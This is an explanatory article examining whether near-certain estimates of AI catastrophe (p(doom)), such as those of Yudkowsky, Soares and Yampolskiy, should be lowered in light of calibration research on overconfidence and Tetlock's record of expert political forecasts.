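# Calibration research and near-certain estimates of AI catastrophe

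## Near-certain claims of AI catastrophe and the objection from calibration

An estimate of AI catastrophe, often called p(doom), is the probability someone gives to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causing human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Most published estimates are below 50 percent, but a few writers give 90 percent or higher. Critics of these high estimates cite psychological research on calibration, the match between the probabilities people state and how often they turn out to be right. Researchers have often found that near-certain judgments are wrong more often than the stated probabilities imply, so the critics conclude that the highest estimates should be lower.

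### The claims and their conditions

The best-known near-certain claim is the thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which Little, Brown published in September 2025. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. They write that if any group builds a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses humans at everything, "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They add that they are not exaggerating for effect.

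The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* agrees with about half of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The reviewer identifies three premises that they defend at length: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and every existing plan for preventing this will fail. The reviewer says they offer very little defence of two other assumptions: that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without giving it long-term goals, and that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense.

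The thesis sentence has no number in it. Other people have supplied one for Yudkowsky: Astral Codex Ten (2023), a blog that has followed the debate for years, lists him as seeming to think more than 90 percent, and Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* has him at roughly 95 to 100. He dislikes the practice. In a thread that the forum post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reprints, he compares p(doom) with the made-up dates for advanced AI that he spent two decades telling people to stop trading at parties. He would sooner ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. His words leave little doubt about his confidence all the same. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls a post of April 2022, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which Yudkowsky wrote: "It's obvious at this point that humanity isn't going to solve the alignment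 problem". (Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what people actually want it to pursue.)

Quotations of the book's thesis tend to lose its condition, and the condition matters a good deal for the arithmetic. Write C for catastrophe and B for "someone builds superintelligence with something like present methods". Then

P(C) = P(C | B) × P(B) + P(C | not B) × P(not B).

Yudkowsky and Soares are near-certain about P(C | B). Suppose a reader puts that at 98 percent and P(B) at 60 percent. Their product is about 59 percent, so the total probability of catastrophe stays far from certainty unless the reader also sees a large risk without B. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism, insists on separating the two probabilities in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He treats the thesis in their book's title as an easy call and the question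 of whether humanity will build superintelligence soon as a hard one. He describes the position as "conditional doom, but also conditional hope".

A commenter on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* points out that developers will build superintelligence with the techniques available at the time, so a probability that assumes present techniques may drastically overstate the actual risk. How serious this problem is depends on how much methods change before then and how generously one reads "anything remotely like" in the phrase about methods.

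Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, goes higher, but reports differ on his figure. Altchek's *Why this AI researcher thinks there's a 99.9% chance AI wipes us out* gives 99.9 percent, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives 99.99 percent, and TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* gives 99.999999 percent. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, the figure "99.99 and many more nines" comes from Fridman's introduction. When Fridman asks for the probability that superintelligent AI destroys human civilization within a hundred years, Yampolskiy answers with an analogy, saying that controlling such a system would take a "perpetual safety machine", which is as impossible as perpetual motion. He says developers would have to write the most complex software ever without bugs on the first try, and keep it that way for a century or more.

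He also counts more outcomes than the one in the book's title. Besides extinction, he includes mass suffering, a world in which people live on like animals in a zoo, and one in which they lose their work and with it their sense of meaning. The zoo scenario is a catastrophe in the usual sense because humans would have lost control, but a world without meaningful jobs would not be one if humans still ran it.

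Yudkowsky rejects Yampolskiy's number, which he quotes as 99.9999 percent. Yudkowsky thinks Yampolskiy wrongly believes he has proved alignment impossible, using a fallacious argument in the style of Gödel's theorems on the limits of formal proof. The two men therefore don't share a single argument, so a flaw in one's case need not be a flaw in the other's.

Most people who worry about AI give much lower figures. In a survey of about 2,700 AI researchers that Altchek cites, the estimate for extinction was 5 percent. According to Axios, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work behind today's AI, gives 10 to 20 percent, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives 10 to 25 percent for a catastrophic outcome. In 2023, Astral Codex Ten put the estimate of the average person working on alignment at about 30 percent. Participants in forecasting tournaments have tended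 to give lower estimates than any of these. The figures don't all refer to the same event, as some people mean extinction and others include the collapse of civilization.

### Credence, odds and calibration

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a statement. It can also be expressed as odds, with a credence of p corresponding to odds of p to 1 − p, so 90 percent is 9 to 1 and 99 percent is 99 to 1. Near 100 percent, small differences in percentage correspond to large differences in odds. Among the reported versions of Yampolskiy's figure, 99.9 percent is 999 to 1, and 99.999999 percent is about 100 million to 1.

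A judgment is near-certain when someone gives a statement a probability of 90 percent or more. A probability of 10 percent or less is equivalent, because the person is then at least 90 percent sure that the statement is false.

According to the definition in *Increasing the accuracy of our judgments*, an exercise on the Effective Altruism Forum, well-calibrated people are right about 90 percent of the time when they say they are 90 percent confident. If someone makes ten statements at 90 percent confidence and seven turn out true, the hit rate, which is the share of statements at a given stated probability that are true, is 70 percent (odds of 7 to 3) instead of the stated 90 percent (9 to 1). In calibration research, this shortfall is called overconfidence.

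Ten statements are too few to show that a speaker is poorly calibrated. If the statements are independent, a perfectly calibrated speaker who is 90 percent confident in each will still get seven or fewer right about 7 percent of the time. With a hundred statements, the chance of getting seventy or fewer right drops below one in a million, so the same hit rate would be nearly conclusive evidence of poor calibration.

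A single outcome cannot show that a 95 percent claim was wrong. If the event doesn't happen, the speaker can fairly reply that one in twenty such claims should fail. The failure is still evidence against the claim, because it was ten times more likely if the right probability was 50 percent than if it was 95 percent. But someone who already had good reason to trust the speaker could still reasonably think 95 percent was right. If the event does happen, the evidence is weaker, favouring 95 percent over 50 percent by a factor of only 1.9.

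The more extreme a probability estimate is, the more a single contrary event counts against it. The physicist Saul Perlmutter (2024) recalls that before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA had officially predicted one failure in 100,000 launches. At that rate, the chance of losing at least one shuttle in the first fifty launches was about 1 in 2,000. At one failure in 100 launches, it would have been about 39 percent, nearly 800 times as high, so a single loss is strong evidence for the higher rate.

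If humanity were flourishing a century after superintelligence arrived, that would also count against Yampolskiy's number. But that test is a long way off, and if the claim of extinction is correct, nobody will be alive to check the result. Cosmos Institute contrasts p(doom) with the work of John Graunt, who in 1662 used London's parish records to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation. No such records exist for AI catastrophe, so a critic who wants evidence about the estimate's reliability has to look at other claims that people made with similar confidence.

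### The objection

Set out in full, the objection has three premises:

1. Near-certain judgments turn out false more often than their stated probabilities allow.
2. Estimates of AI catastrophe at 90 percent or more are near-certain judgments of that kind.
3. The credence we place in a judgment should follow the record of judgments of its kind.

Therefore the near-certain estimates of AI catastrophe should be lower.

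The argument works only if "kind" means the same thing throughout. A bad record on trivia questions gives no direct reason to distrust an engineer's judgment about a bridge, so the critic has to show that a forecast about superintelligence resembles the judgments that calibration studies have found unreliable. Hinton, who has offered an estimate of his own, told CNN that "anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess", according to Axios. If he is right, that helps the critic, because the estimates are then intuitive judgments of roughly the sort that calibration studies measure. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably reply that they reached theirs by argument.

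Reviewers of the 2025 book have made this objection less rigorously. Bayesian Investor's *If Anyone Builds It* (2025), by a blogger who wrote a master's thesis on neural networks in 1993, describes the book as "dark, implausibly certain of doom". The reviewer invokes the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's First Law, which holds that a distinguished elderly scientist is almost certainly right to call something possible and very probably wrong to call it impossible. The law is an informal claim about how often such judgments prove right. It bears on the authors' confidence that various strategies for making AI safe cannot work, but not on their warnings about what AI could do.

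The same reviewer starts from the assumption that nothing ever happens, a rule of thumb borrowed from superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in large forecasting tournaments. The rule has helped the reviewer make money on the stock market. It also made the reviewer complacent about COVID, after a century of pandemics that did the United States less harm than alarmists had predicted. The reviewer thinks people should start with a strong presumption against apocalyptic warnings but be able to abandon it.

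Writing in the Guardian, Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, appeals more directly to the record of failed predictions of disaster. His examples run from Malthus on population to the Y2K computer bug, and include one of Yudkowsky's own, that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". He concedes, however, that a person can be "overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

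Defenders of the near-certain estimates build on that concession. They reply that the case for AI catastrophe is a reasoned argument about a new kind of event, and that a critic must find the faulty step in it. In their view, other people's errors about other matters do not show which step is wrong.

Harms also objects that attacking Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence is an ad hominem that doesn't address their thesis. They argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, not that readers should believe this with more than 90 percent probability. Harms is right that overconfident people can hold true beliefs. But a reader who can't check every step has to decide how much weight to give the authors' certainty, so their confidence and its likely reliability are plainly relevant. Harms more or less grants this when he writes that a non-expert who finishes the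 book as pessimistic as its authors is making an error, because no single book on a controversial topic should leave anyone extremely confident.

Harms also thinks that the reviewer he is answering, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, is arguably more confident than the authors the blogger criticizes. The blogger puts the chance of extinction or disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6 percent, so he is 97.4 percent confident that it won't happen. Yet the blogger had himself said that the difficulty of prediction is a reason to avoid extreme confidence in either direction. However, most particular disasters that people imagine never occur, so a low probability for one of them can be well calibrated where a high probability would not be. Whether that helps the blogger depends on whether AI catastrophe belongs among those imagined disasters, which is the same dispute about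 kinds as before.

Someone can accept the whole objection and still be very frightened. Lowering an estimate from 95 percent to 60 leaves catastrophe more likely than not, and lowering it to 10 leaves a risk that no regulator would tolerate in an aircraft. The Argument reports Yudkowsky's comparison to a plane with a 50-50 chance of crashing on take-off, which you would ground before calling the engineers. Bentham's Bulldog, whose estimate is 2.6 percent, still thinks a misaligned superintelligence is much more likely than a car accident to kill any given reader. Bayesian Investor called the book implausibly certain but wants to prepare for a possible shutdown of AI development around 2027.

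The correction has more effect on the choice of remedy. Bentham's Bulldog worries that readers who think doom is certain will conclude that a ban is the only thing worth trying, even though alignment research and many smaller measures could each reduce the risk. Harms answers that Yudkowsky and Soares also value alignment research and want a halt to give it time to succeed.

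## Laboratory studies of people who say they are certain

Much of the evidence that near-certain judgments are wrong too often comes from simple experiments. Psychologists ask volunteers general-knowledge questions, have them state how sure they are of each answer, and count how many answers at each level of confidence are right. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein focused on the highest levels of confidence in *Knowing with Certainty* (1977). Later researchers have mostly agreed that people make these errors but argued about why.

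### The 1977 experiments

The first experiment had 361 volunteers and four question formats. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the early research, illustrates the usual formats with questions about absinthe. In one, people say what absinthe is and then how likely their answer is to be right. In another, they give the probability that a single statement is true, such as "Absinthe is a precious stone." In a third, they choose between two answers, a precious stone or a liqueur, and give a probability from 50 to 100 percent that their choice is correct. In the fourth, they also see two answers, but give a probability from 0 to 100 percent that a particular one is correct.

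When people said they were certain of an answer, they were wrong about 17 to 30 percent of the time, depending on the format. Perfectly calibrated people would have made no errors on those answers.

Someone who feels 99.5 percent sure may well round up to 100 on a percentage scale. In their next three experiments, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein therefore asked for odds, which have no upper limit. In Experiment 2, subjects judged which of two causes of death is more common in the United States. Their hit rates at four levels of stated odds were as follows.

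| Stated odds | Probability the odds imply | Hit rate | Errors the odds allow per 1,000 answers | Errors per 1,000 at the observed hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | 90.9% | 66% | 91 | 340 |
| 100:1 | 99.0% | 73% | 10 | 270 |
| 1,000:1 | 99.9% | 81% | 1 | 190 |
| 1,000,000:1 | 99.9999% | 90% | 0.001 | 100 |

Subjects who gave higher odds were right more often. But between the top and bottom rows, the stated odds rise by a factor of 100,000, while the error rate falls only from 34 to 10 percent. Lichtenstein and colleagues had already concluded from earlier work that people act as though they can make much finer distinctions in their uncertainty than they really can.

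To test whether the volunteers were overconfident because they misunderstood odds, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave a new group a 20-minute lecture on probability before the questions. This group used extreme odds less often and did somewhat better, but it was still overconfident.

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) report in *Reasons for Confidence* that the 1977 subjects believed in their certainty enough to risk money on it, which suggests that "a million to one" was not just loose talk. Consistently betting on that certainty would have lost them money. For example, someone who stakes 100 dollars to win one, and is right 73 percent of the time, loses about 26 dollars per bet on average.

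### Harder questions, more overconfidence

The gap between confidence and accuracy depends heavily on how hard the questions are. People tend to be more overconfident on harder sets of questions and are often underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Researchers usually measure a set's difficulty by the percentage of answers that people get right, and average overconfidence by subtracting that percentage from the average stated confidence. According to *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000), early work by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff put the change from overconfidence to underconfidence at about 75 percent correct.

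If the effect is real, people don't lower their confidence enough as questions get harder. Their 95 percent estimates would then be least trustworthy on the hardest subjects, which would be a reason to doubt claims of near-certainty about them. But the apparent effect of difficulty may instead result from how experimenters choose their questions.

### Did the experimenters pick misleading questions?

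Almost everyone wrongly answers that New York is farther north than Rome, according to Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) in *Probabilistic Mental Models*. They point out that quiz writers are likely to choose a question like this, whereas nobody bothers to ask whether Berlin is north of Rome. Lichtenstein and colleagues had warned in 1976 that a study with only a few questions might include too many "deceptive" ones, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia.

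Gigerenzer and colleagues turned this worry into a theory of confidence. When people can't remember an answer, they look for a cue that usually goes with the right one. For instance, when asked which of two German cities is larger, they may recall that one has a soccer team in the top national league. Among West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, when only one city in a pair had such a team, that city was larger in 91 percent of cases. A person who has absorbed this pattern will feel about 91 percent confident and, over all such pairs, will be right 91 percent of the time. If an experimenter fills a quiz with the exceptions, the person's confidence stays at 91 percent but their accuracy falls sharply, even though they have judged the cue's reliability correctly.

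Testing the theory required questions that nobody had picked, so 25 cities were drawn at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Eighty students at the University of Konstanz judged which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. For comparison, they also answered 50 ordinary general-knowledge questions from an earlier study.

On the ordinary questions, the students were right 52.9 percent of the time but their confidence averaged 66.7 percent, an overconfidence of 13.8 percentage points. On the city questions, they were right 71.7 percent of the time and their confidence averaged 70.8 percent, a slight underconfidence of 0.9 points. A second experiment, with 97 new students and a fresh random sample of 21 cities, gave similar results. Overconfidence was 15.4 points on the ordinary questions and 2.8 on the city questions.

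These averages cover the whole confidence scale from 50 to 100 percent, but results at the top of the scale differ. In the first experiment, answers that the students called 100 percent certain were right 72.4 percent of the time on the ordinary questions and 90.8 percent of the time on the randomly sampled ones. Random sampling removed about two-thirds of the errors among these answers but still left about one answer in eleven wrong. Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute such errors to false memories, since people who think they remember an answer say 100 percent without looking for cues.

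The 9 percent figure is imprecise. Each city appeared in 24 of the 300 pairs, so one widely misjudged city could have caused many of the errors.

Many students recognized that some of the answers they called certain were wrong. After the first experiment, Gigerenzer and colleagues asked them what share of their "100 percent" answers they thought were correct. Across both sets of questions, the average estimate was 93 percent, and 88.8 percent were actually correct. In the second experiment, students were told, orally and in writing, that X percent of the answers they marked X percent should be correct. Even so, 67 of the 97 later estimated that some of their certain answers were wrong. Most explained that they had been fully confident in each answer, but knew that some would turn out false and couldn't tell which.

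A warning didn't help either. Half the students in the first experiment read beforehand that people in earlier studies had overestimated their knowledge, but their confidence was indistinguishable from the other students'. Offering a prize for the best performance raised confidence slightly but not accuracy.

### The reply from difficulty

The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected in 1992 that the random city questions were also much easier. The students got 72 percent of them right, against 53 percent of the general-knowledge questions, so the hard-easy effect alone might explain why only the latter produced overconfidence. Gigerenzer and colleagues had shown that 50 city questions as difficult as the general-knowledge ones produced the same overconfidence. That shows the topic wasn't responsible but leaves open whether difficulty was, because picking questions that many people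 miss makes a set both hard and misleading. In their own studies, which used questions about American states, Griffin and Tversky found overconfidence when the questions were hard.

By 1998 there were enough studies to separate the two explanations. Juslin and colleagues gathered results from 95 groups of subjects who had answered selected questions and 35 groups who had answered randomly sampled ones, all with two possible answers. Average confidence was 73 percent in both collections, but accuracy was 64 percent on the selected questions and 72 percent on the random ones, so overconfidence was 9 points and 1 point respectively. When they compared hard sets matched for difficulty, at 65 percent correct, overconfidence was 10 points on the selected questions and 5 on the random ones.

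The matched comparison gives both sides some support. Question selection doubles overconfidence at the same level of difficulty. But the 5 points that remain are more than sampling error (the 95 percent confidence interval is 3 to 7 points), and they appear on hard questions that nobody chose for being misleading.

Juslin and colleagues attribute much of that remainder to statistical artifacts. Suppose four people are each 75 percent confident on average and would each get 75 percent right in the long run. On a short quiz, two might score 80 percent and two 70 percent by luck. The first pair would look underconfident by 5 points and the second overconfident by 5, so a researcher who plotted overconfidence against accuracy would see a perfect hard-easy effect where none exists. The limits of the confidence scale add to the problem. When each question has two possible answers, stated confidence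 can only range from 50 to 100 percent, so any deviation in average confidence counts as overconfidence on a quiz where people do no better than guessing, and as underconfidence on one where everyone is right.

After correcting 17 of their own data sets for both problems, they estimated that people would be overconfident by 3 points on a random set where half the answers are right. The uncorrected figure across all the random sets had been about 12. However, the corrected estimate is very uncertain. The slope relating overconfidence to accuracy was −0.20, give or take 0.27, so it could be zero or nearly as steep as the uncorrected slope of −0.53. They advise caution because each correction rests on assumptions and errors may accumulate when the corrections are combined.

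Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, mathematically derived the conditions under which a hard-easy effect appears and concluded that judges of every type will show one in almost all cases. Finding the effect in a group of people is therefore weak evidence of how they think. A listener should still expect more overconfidence on questions that most people get wrong, but it is difficult to know in advance which questions those are.

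### Noise in the stated number

Besides selection, errors at the top of the scale may also arise because people are imprecise when they put their feelings of confidence into numbers. The same person with the same evidence might write 80 percent on one occasion and 90 on another. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev et al., 1994) addresses this imprecision, starting from an apparent contradiction between two bodies of research. Researchers generally find people underconfident when they revise their opinions in light of new evidence, but overconfident when they answer quiz questions. Random error in the stated numbers can produce both results.

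An invented example shows how. A person answers 1,000 questions, and their inner confidence is perfectly calibrated. They feel 60 percent sure of 100 answers, and 60 of those are right. They feel 80 percent sure of 800, and 640 are right. They feel certain of the last 100, and all are right. But they sometimes write down the wrong confidence level. Of the answers they feel 80 percent sure of, they mark one in ten as 100 percent and one in ten as 60. Of the answers at 60 and at 100 percent, where an error can go only one way, they mark one in ten as 80. A researcher who sees only the written numbers then gets this result.

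| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 170 | 118 | 69% |
| 80% | 660 | 528 | 80% |
| 100% | 170 | 154 | 91% |

The calibration curve, which plots hit rate against stated confidence, should run along the diagonal. Here it is flatter, so the person looks underconfident at the bottom and overconfident at the top, although average confidence and average accuracy are both exactly 80 percent. The hit rate in the top row is too low because far more answers start at 80 percent than at 100. Eighty of the former end up in the "certain" category, nearly as many as the 90 that belong there, and 16 of those 80 are wrong.

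The contradiction that Erev et al. describe appears in the same figures. Only 91 percent of the written "100 percent" answers are right, so a researcher who starts from those answers finds overconfidence. A researcher who starts instead from the 100 answers that deserved certainty finds underconfidence, because the person gave them 98 percent on average.

Juslin and colleagues pooled almost 40,000 answers to randomly sampled questions and fitted a model in which people's underlying confidence is unbiased and the only flaw is noise in their responses. The model closely reproduced the observed curve, but it required considerable noise, with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points on a scale only 50 points wide. The fit shows that noise alone could explain errors among answers people called certain. It doesn't prove that noise is the cause, because a real bias confined to extreme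 judgments could produce a similar curve.

Noise can explain the errors without assuming that people flatter themselves or ignore contrary evidence, but it doesn't make their claims of certainty more reliable. In the example, an answer stated as certain is still wrong 9 percent of the time. A listener hears only the stated number, and should discount it by the same amount whether the cause is vanity or imprecision.

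The cause does affect which speakers deserve the discount. Momentary slips would make a person's estimate vary from day to day, so someone who has given the same figure for years is probably not making them. But Juslin and colleagues also count lasting differences in how people translate confidence into numbers as a source of noise. Asking someone again won't reveal that they say "95 percent" when another person with the same confidence would say "80 percent".

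### What remains at the top of the scale

On two-choice general-knowledge questions, average overconfidence nearly disappears when researchers sample the questions at random. Juslin and colleagues say these data give little or no support to the idea that humans have a built-in bias towards overconfidence. Their argument concerns averages over the whole confidence scale, and they agree that the hit rate for answers given with 100 percent confidence routinely falls short of 100 percent. The best single figure for those answers is the 90.8 percent from the Konstanz experiment, or odds of about 10 to 1, which is far better than the worst of the 1977 results but still far from certainty.

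People do worse when they express near-certainty as a range. In many studies, researchers asked for a low and a high number that the true value should fall outside only 2 percent of the time. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that it fell outside 20 to 50 percent of the time. Noise and the format of the question probably account for much of this too. Juslin and colleagues cite later experiments in which most of the extra overconfidence came from how random error interacts with ranges, and a modest part came from people staying too close to their first guess. Even so, when a forecaster says a project's cost will almost certainly lie between two figures, the practical advice is to widen the range a good deal.

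### Listing reasons against one's own answer

If overconfidence comes partly from how people weigh evidence, weighing it more carefully should help. Koriat and colleagues suspected that people settle on an answer and then notice mainly what supports it. In their first experiment, students answered ten questions in the normal way. They then answered ten more, but before choosing each answer they wrote down every reason they could find for and against both options and rated each reason's strength. This took about three minutes a question.

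Average overconfidence among the 68 students in the analysis fell from 9.1 percentage points to 2.8, more because accuracy rose (from 62.9 to 66.9 percent) than because confidence fell (from 72.0 to 69.7 percent). Koriat and colleagues called the resulting calibration one of the best they had observed. The remaining overconfidence was mostly in answers that students had given a probability of 90 or 100 percent.

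The ratings suggest why. Students' confidence correlated strongly with the strength of the first reason they gave for the answer they chose (0.66). It did not correlate with the strength of the first reason for the answer they rejected (0.00) or the first reason against the one they chose (−0.02), even though they had written those reasons down themselves.

A second experiment, with 200 volunteers, tested supporting and contrary reasons separately. Writing one reason in favour of the chosen answer barely changed overconfidence, which went from 9.8 points to 9.4. Writing one reason against it reduced overconfidence from 7.4 points to 5.2. That drop was not statistically significant, although a broader measure of the match between confidence and accuracy improved significantly. Subjects found it hard to write contrary reasons, and the analysis left out 11 who had written only or mostly supporting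 reasons when asked for contrary ones.

Gigerenzer and colleagues think the second experiment counts against the idea that people neglect contrary evidence, because the effects were so small. They also cite a replication in which Fischhoff and a colleague found no effect of contrary reasons. Their theory predicts this, since a person who searches for one more cue is as likely to become more confident as less. A single token objection therefore seems to do little. The larger gain in the first experiment came from a full survey of both sides, but that comparison was less clean because every student did the ordinary questions first. Still, Koriat and colleagues found no sign in the second experiment that practice alone improves calibration.

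Defenders of near-certain estimates of AI catastrophe say they reached them by argument. Three minutes on a trivia question is hardly comparable to years of work on a problem, but the experiment suggests what to look for in their arguments. Evidence that an author searched seriously for contrary reasons, and let them affect the estimate, is a better guide to whether the author's confidence is justified than a long list of supporting reasons, which is little help.

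### From trivia to forecasts

Quiz writers already know the answers and can choose questions because they are tricky, but nobody can choose questions about the future that way. Gigerenzer and colleagues discuss a 1987 experiment in which the psychologists Ronis and Yates asked people general-knowledge questions and questions about who would win upcoming basketball games. People got fewer of the basketball predictions right, yet they were less overconfident about them. Anyone who applies the error rates from selected trivia to forecasts may therefore overcorrect.

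Other differences suggest a larger gap between confidence and accuracy. In a two-choice quiz, a person who knows nothing is still right half the time, which keeps hit rates up even among overconfident people. A forecaster who picks one of many possible futures can be right far less often. If only one in twenty predictions of some type comes true, someone with no insight who makes them at 95 percent confidence will be wrong 95 percent of the time. The subjects also gave quick judgments, and Gigerenzer and colleagues limit their theory to immediate confidence, excluding confidence reached after long reflection. Years of study might give an expert knowledge that the students lacked, or just more reasons for a conclusion the expert already held.

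Experience can help in some fields. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that weather forecasters, who had given probabilities every day for years, were quite well calibrated, so the errors of laboratory volunteers are not a fixed property of the human mind. The trivia experiments show that people can sincerely feel certain, and even bet money on their answers, yet be wrong one time in ten or more. They don't measure the error rate of experts who make predictions about complicated events in their own field. Measuring that requires collecting such predictions and waiting for the outcomes, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock did with experts on politics.

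## Tetlock's record of political experts' forecasts

In 1984 Philip Tetlock was the most junior member of a National Research Council committee on American-Soviet relations. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), an article in The Atlantic, he noticed that his eminent colleagues made authoritative predictions that contradicted one another, and that counterarguments had no effect on them. He decided to score experts' predictions, and over almost twenty years he collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living and had about 12 years' experience on average. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

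Collins describes the method in a summary also titled *Expert Political Judgment*. Each question had three possible outcomes, and the expert rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10. One question might be whether a government would lose ground, hold its position or grow stronger at the next election. Another might be whether economic growth would be below 1.75 percent, above 3.25 percent or in between. A rating of 7 means 70 percent, so ratings of 0, 1, 9 and 10 are near-certain judgments.

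Sources disagree about how many forecasts Tetlock collected. A blog post, *Among all forms of mistake, prophecy is the most gratuitous* (2010), gives about 28,000, or roughly 100 per expert, and *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) gives about 29,000. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, give 82,361. Probably the larger number counts ratings and the smaller ones count answered questions, since each answer consists of three ratings. A third of 82,361 is about 27,450, or 97 per expert. Because 82,361 isn't divisible by three, a few answers must have been incomplete or had another format if this is right. The smaller count is a better measure of how much evidence there is, because the first two ratings in an answer determine the third.

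### How Tetlock scored the forecasts

Tetlock scored each expert on calibration and on discrimination, which is the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't. A weather forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning in a place where it rains on 30 percent of days has perfect calibration and no discrimination.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, set out the standard formulas for a later study. Group the forecasts by stated probability f, and let n be the number of forecasts in a group and h the group's hit rate. Let N be the number of forecasts in all groups together and b the share of all the outcomes that happened. Then, adding up over the groups,

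calibration error = Σ n(f − h)² / N

discrimination = Σ n(h − b)² / N

A good forecaster has a low calibration error and high discrimination. The two combine into the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't):

Brier score = calibration error + b(1 − b) − discrimination

Lower Brier scores are better. The middle term depends only on the questions, so forecasters who answer the same questions differ only in the other two.

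### The 15 and 27 percent figures

Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports that about 15 percent of the events to which experts gave little or no chance happened anyway, and about 27 percent of the events they called sure things did not happen. Writers who cite the study often quote these two results, as the physicist Leonard Mlodinow does in his New York Times review of Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015).

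The figures cover only the two ends of the scale. "Sure things" most naturally means ratings of 10. "Little or no chance" is vaguer, and could mean ratings of 0 alone or ratings of 0 and 1 together. A rating of 8 counts toward neither figure, so the 27 percent is how often political experts were wrong when they said they were sure, not their overall error rate.

The two figures also overlap a great deal, since the "impossible" events that happened are largely the same errors as the sure things that failed. An expert who gives one outcome a 10 has to give the other two a 0. In 27 out of 100 such answers, the outcome rated 10 fails to happen and one of the outcomes rated 0 happens instead. That makes 27 surprises among 200 ratings of 0, or 13.5 percent, close to the 15 percent for all events rated 0. Answers such as 6, 4 and 0 could account for the difference.

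The experts' certainty was informative, even though they were often wrong. A blind guess among three outcomes is right one time in three, which is odds of 1 to 2. Outcomes the experts rated 10, or certain, happened 73 percent of the time, which is odds of 2.7 to 1, so a rating of 10 raised the odds about fivefold. In the Konstanz experiment with randomly sampled cities, a student's certainty raised the odds about tenfold, from even to 10 to 1. The experts did worse than the students, but the raw failure rates of 27 and 9 percent exaggerate the gap because the students had only two answers to choose from.

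### How much could rounding explain?

An expert who was 96 percent sure of an outcome could not record that exact estimate. The nearest rating was 10, so Tetlock's records would show the expert as certain. Some of the 27 percent must come from this rounding, and it is easy to set an upper limit on how much.

If experts rounded to the nearest whole number, a 10 stood for a belief of at least 95 percent, so perfectly calibrated experts would have been wrong on at most 5 percent of their sure things. But ratings also had to add up to 10. Someone whose beliefs are 92, 4 and 4 percent would round them to 9, 0 and 0, and might then write 10, 0 and 0 to fix the total. A belief just over 90 percent could thus be recorded as certainty, which raises the maximum error rate to 10 percent. If Mlodinow's "sure things" also included ratings of 9, which could stand for beliefs as low as 85 percent, rounding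 would account for at most 15 percent. Rounding therefore leaves at least 12 of the 27 percentage points unexplained, or at least 17 on the more natural reading that only 10s counted as sure things.

The 15 percent figure is less secure. If it covers only ratings of 0, rounding explains at most a third of it. If it also covers ratings of 1, which could stand for beliefs of up to 15 percent, calibrated experts could in principle have produced all of it. That is hard to believe, because nearly all the ratings in the group would have to be 1s from people who almost wrote 2. Still, the 27 percent figure is the safer one to cite alone.

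Random error in the ratings, the noise that Erev et al. described in laboratory data, may explain part of what rounding doesn't.

Because the scale was coarse, experts who were 96 percent sure and experts who were 99.99 percent sure all wrote 10. Nobody can tell from these data whether the second group was right more often, or by how much.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

Most of the obvious factors, including years of experience and forecasting within one's own specialty, made no difference to how well Tetlock's experts did. Their style of thinking did make a difference, and he named the two styles after a line by the Greek poet Archilochus that Isaiah Berlin had used in an essay on Tolstoy: the fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing. *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the first chapter of Tetlock (2005), describes foxes as people who draw on an eclectic mix of traditions and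 accept ambiguity and contradiction, and hedgehogs as people who work devotedly within one tradition and apply its formulas to ill-defined problems. Foxes scored better on both calibration and discrimination.

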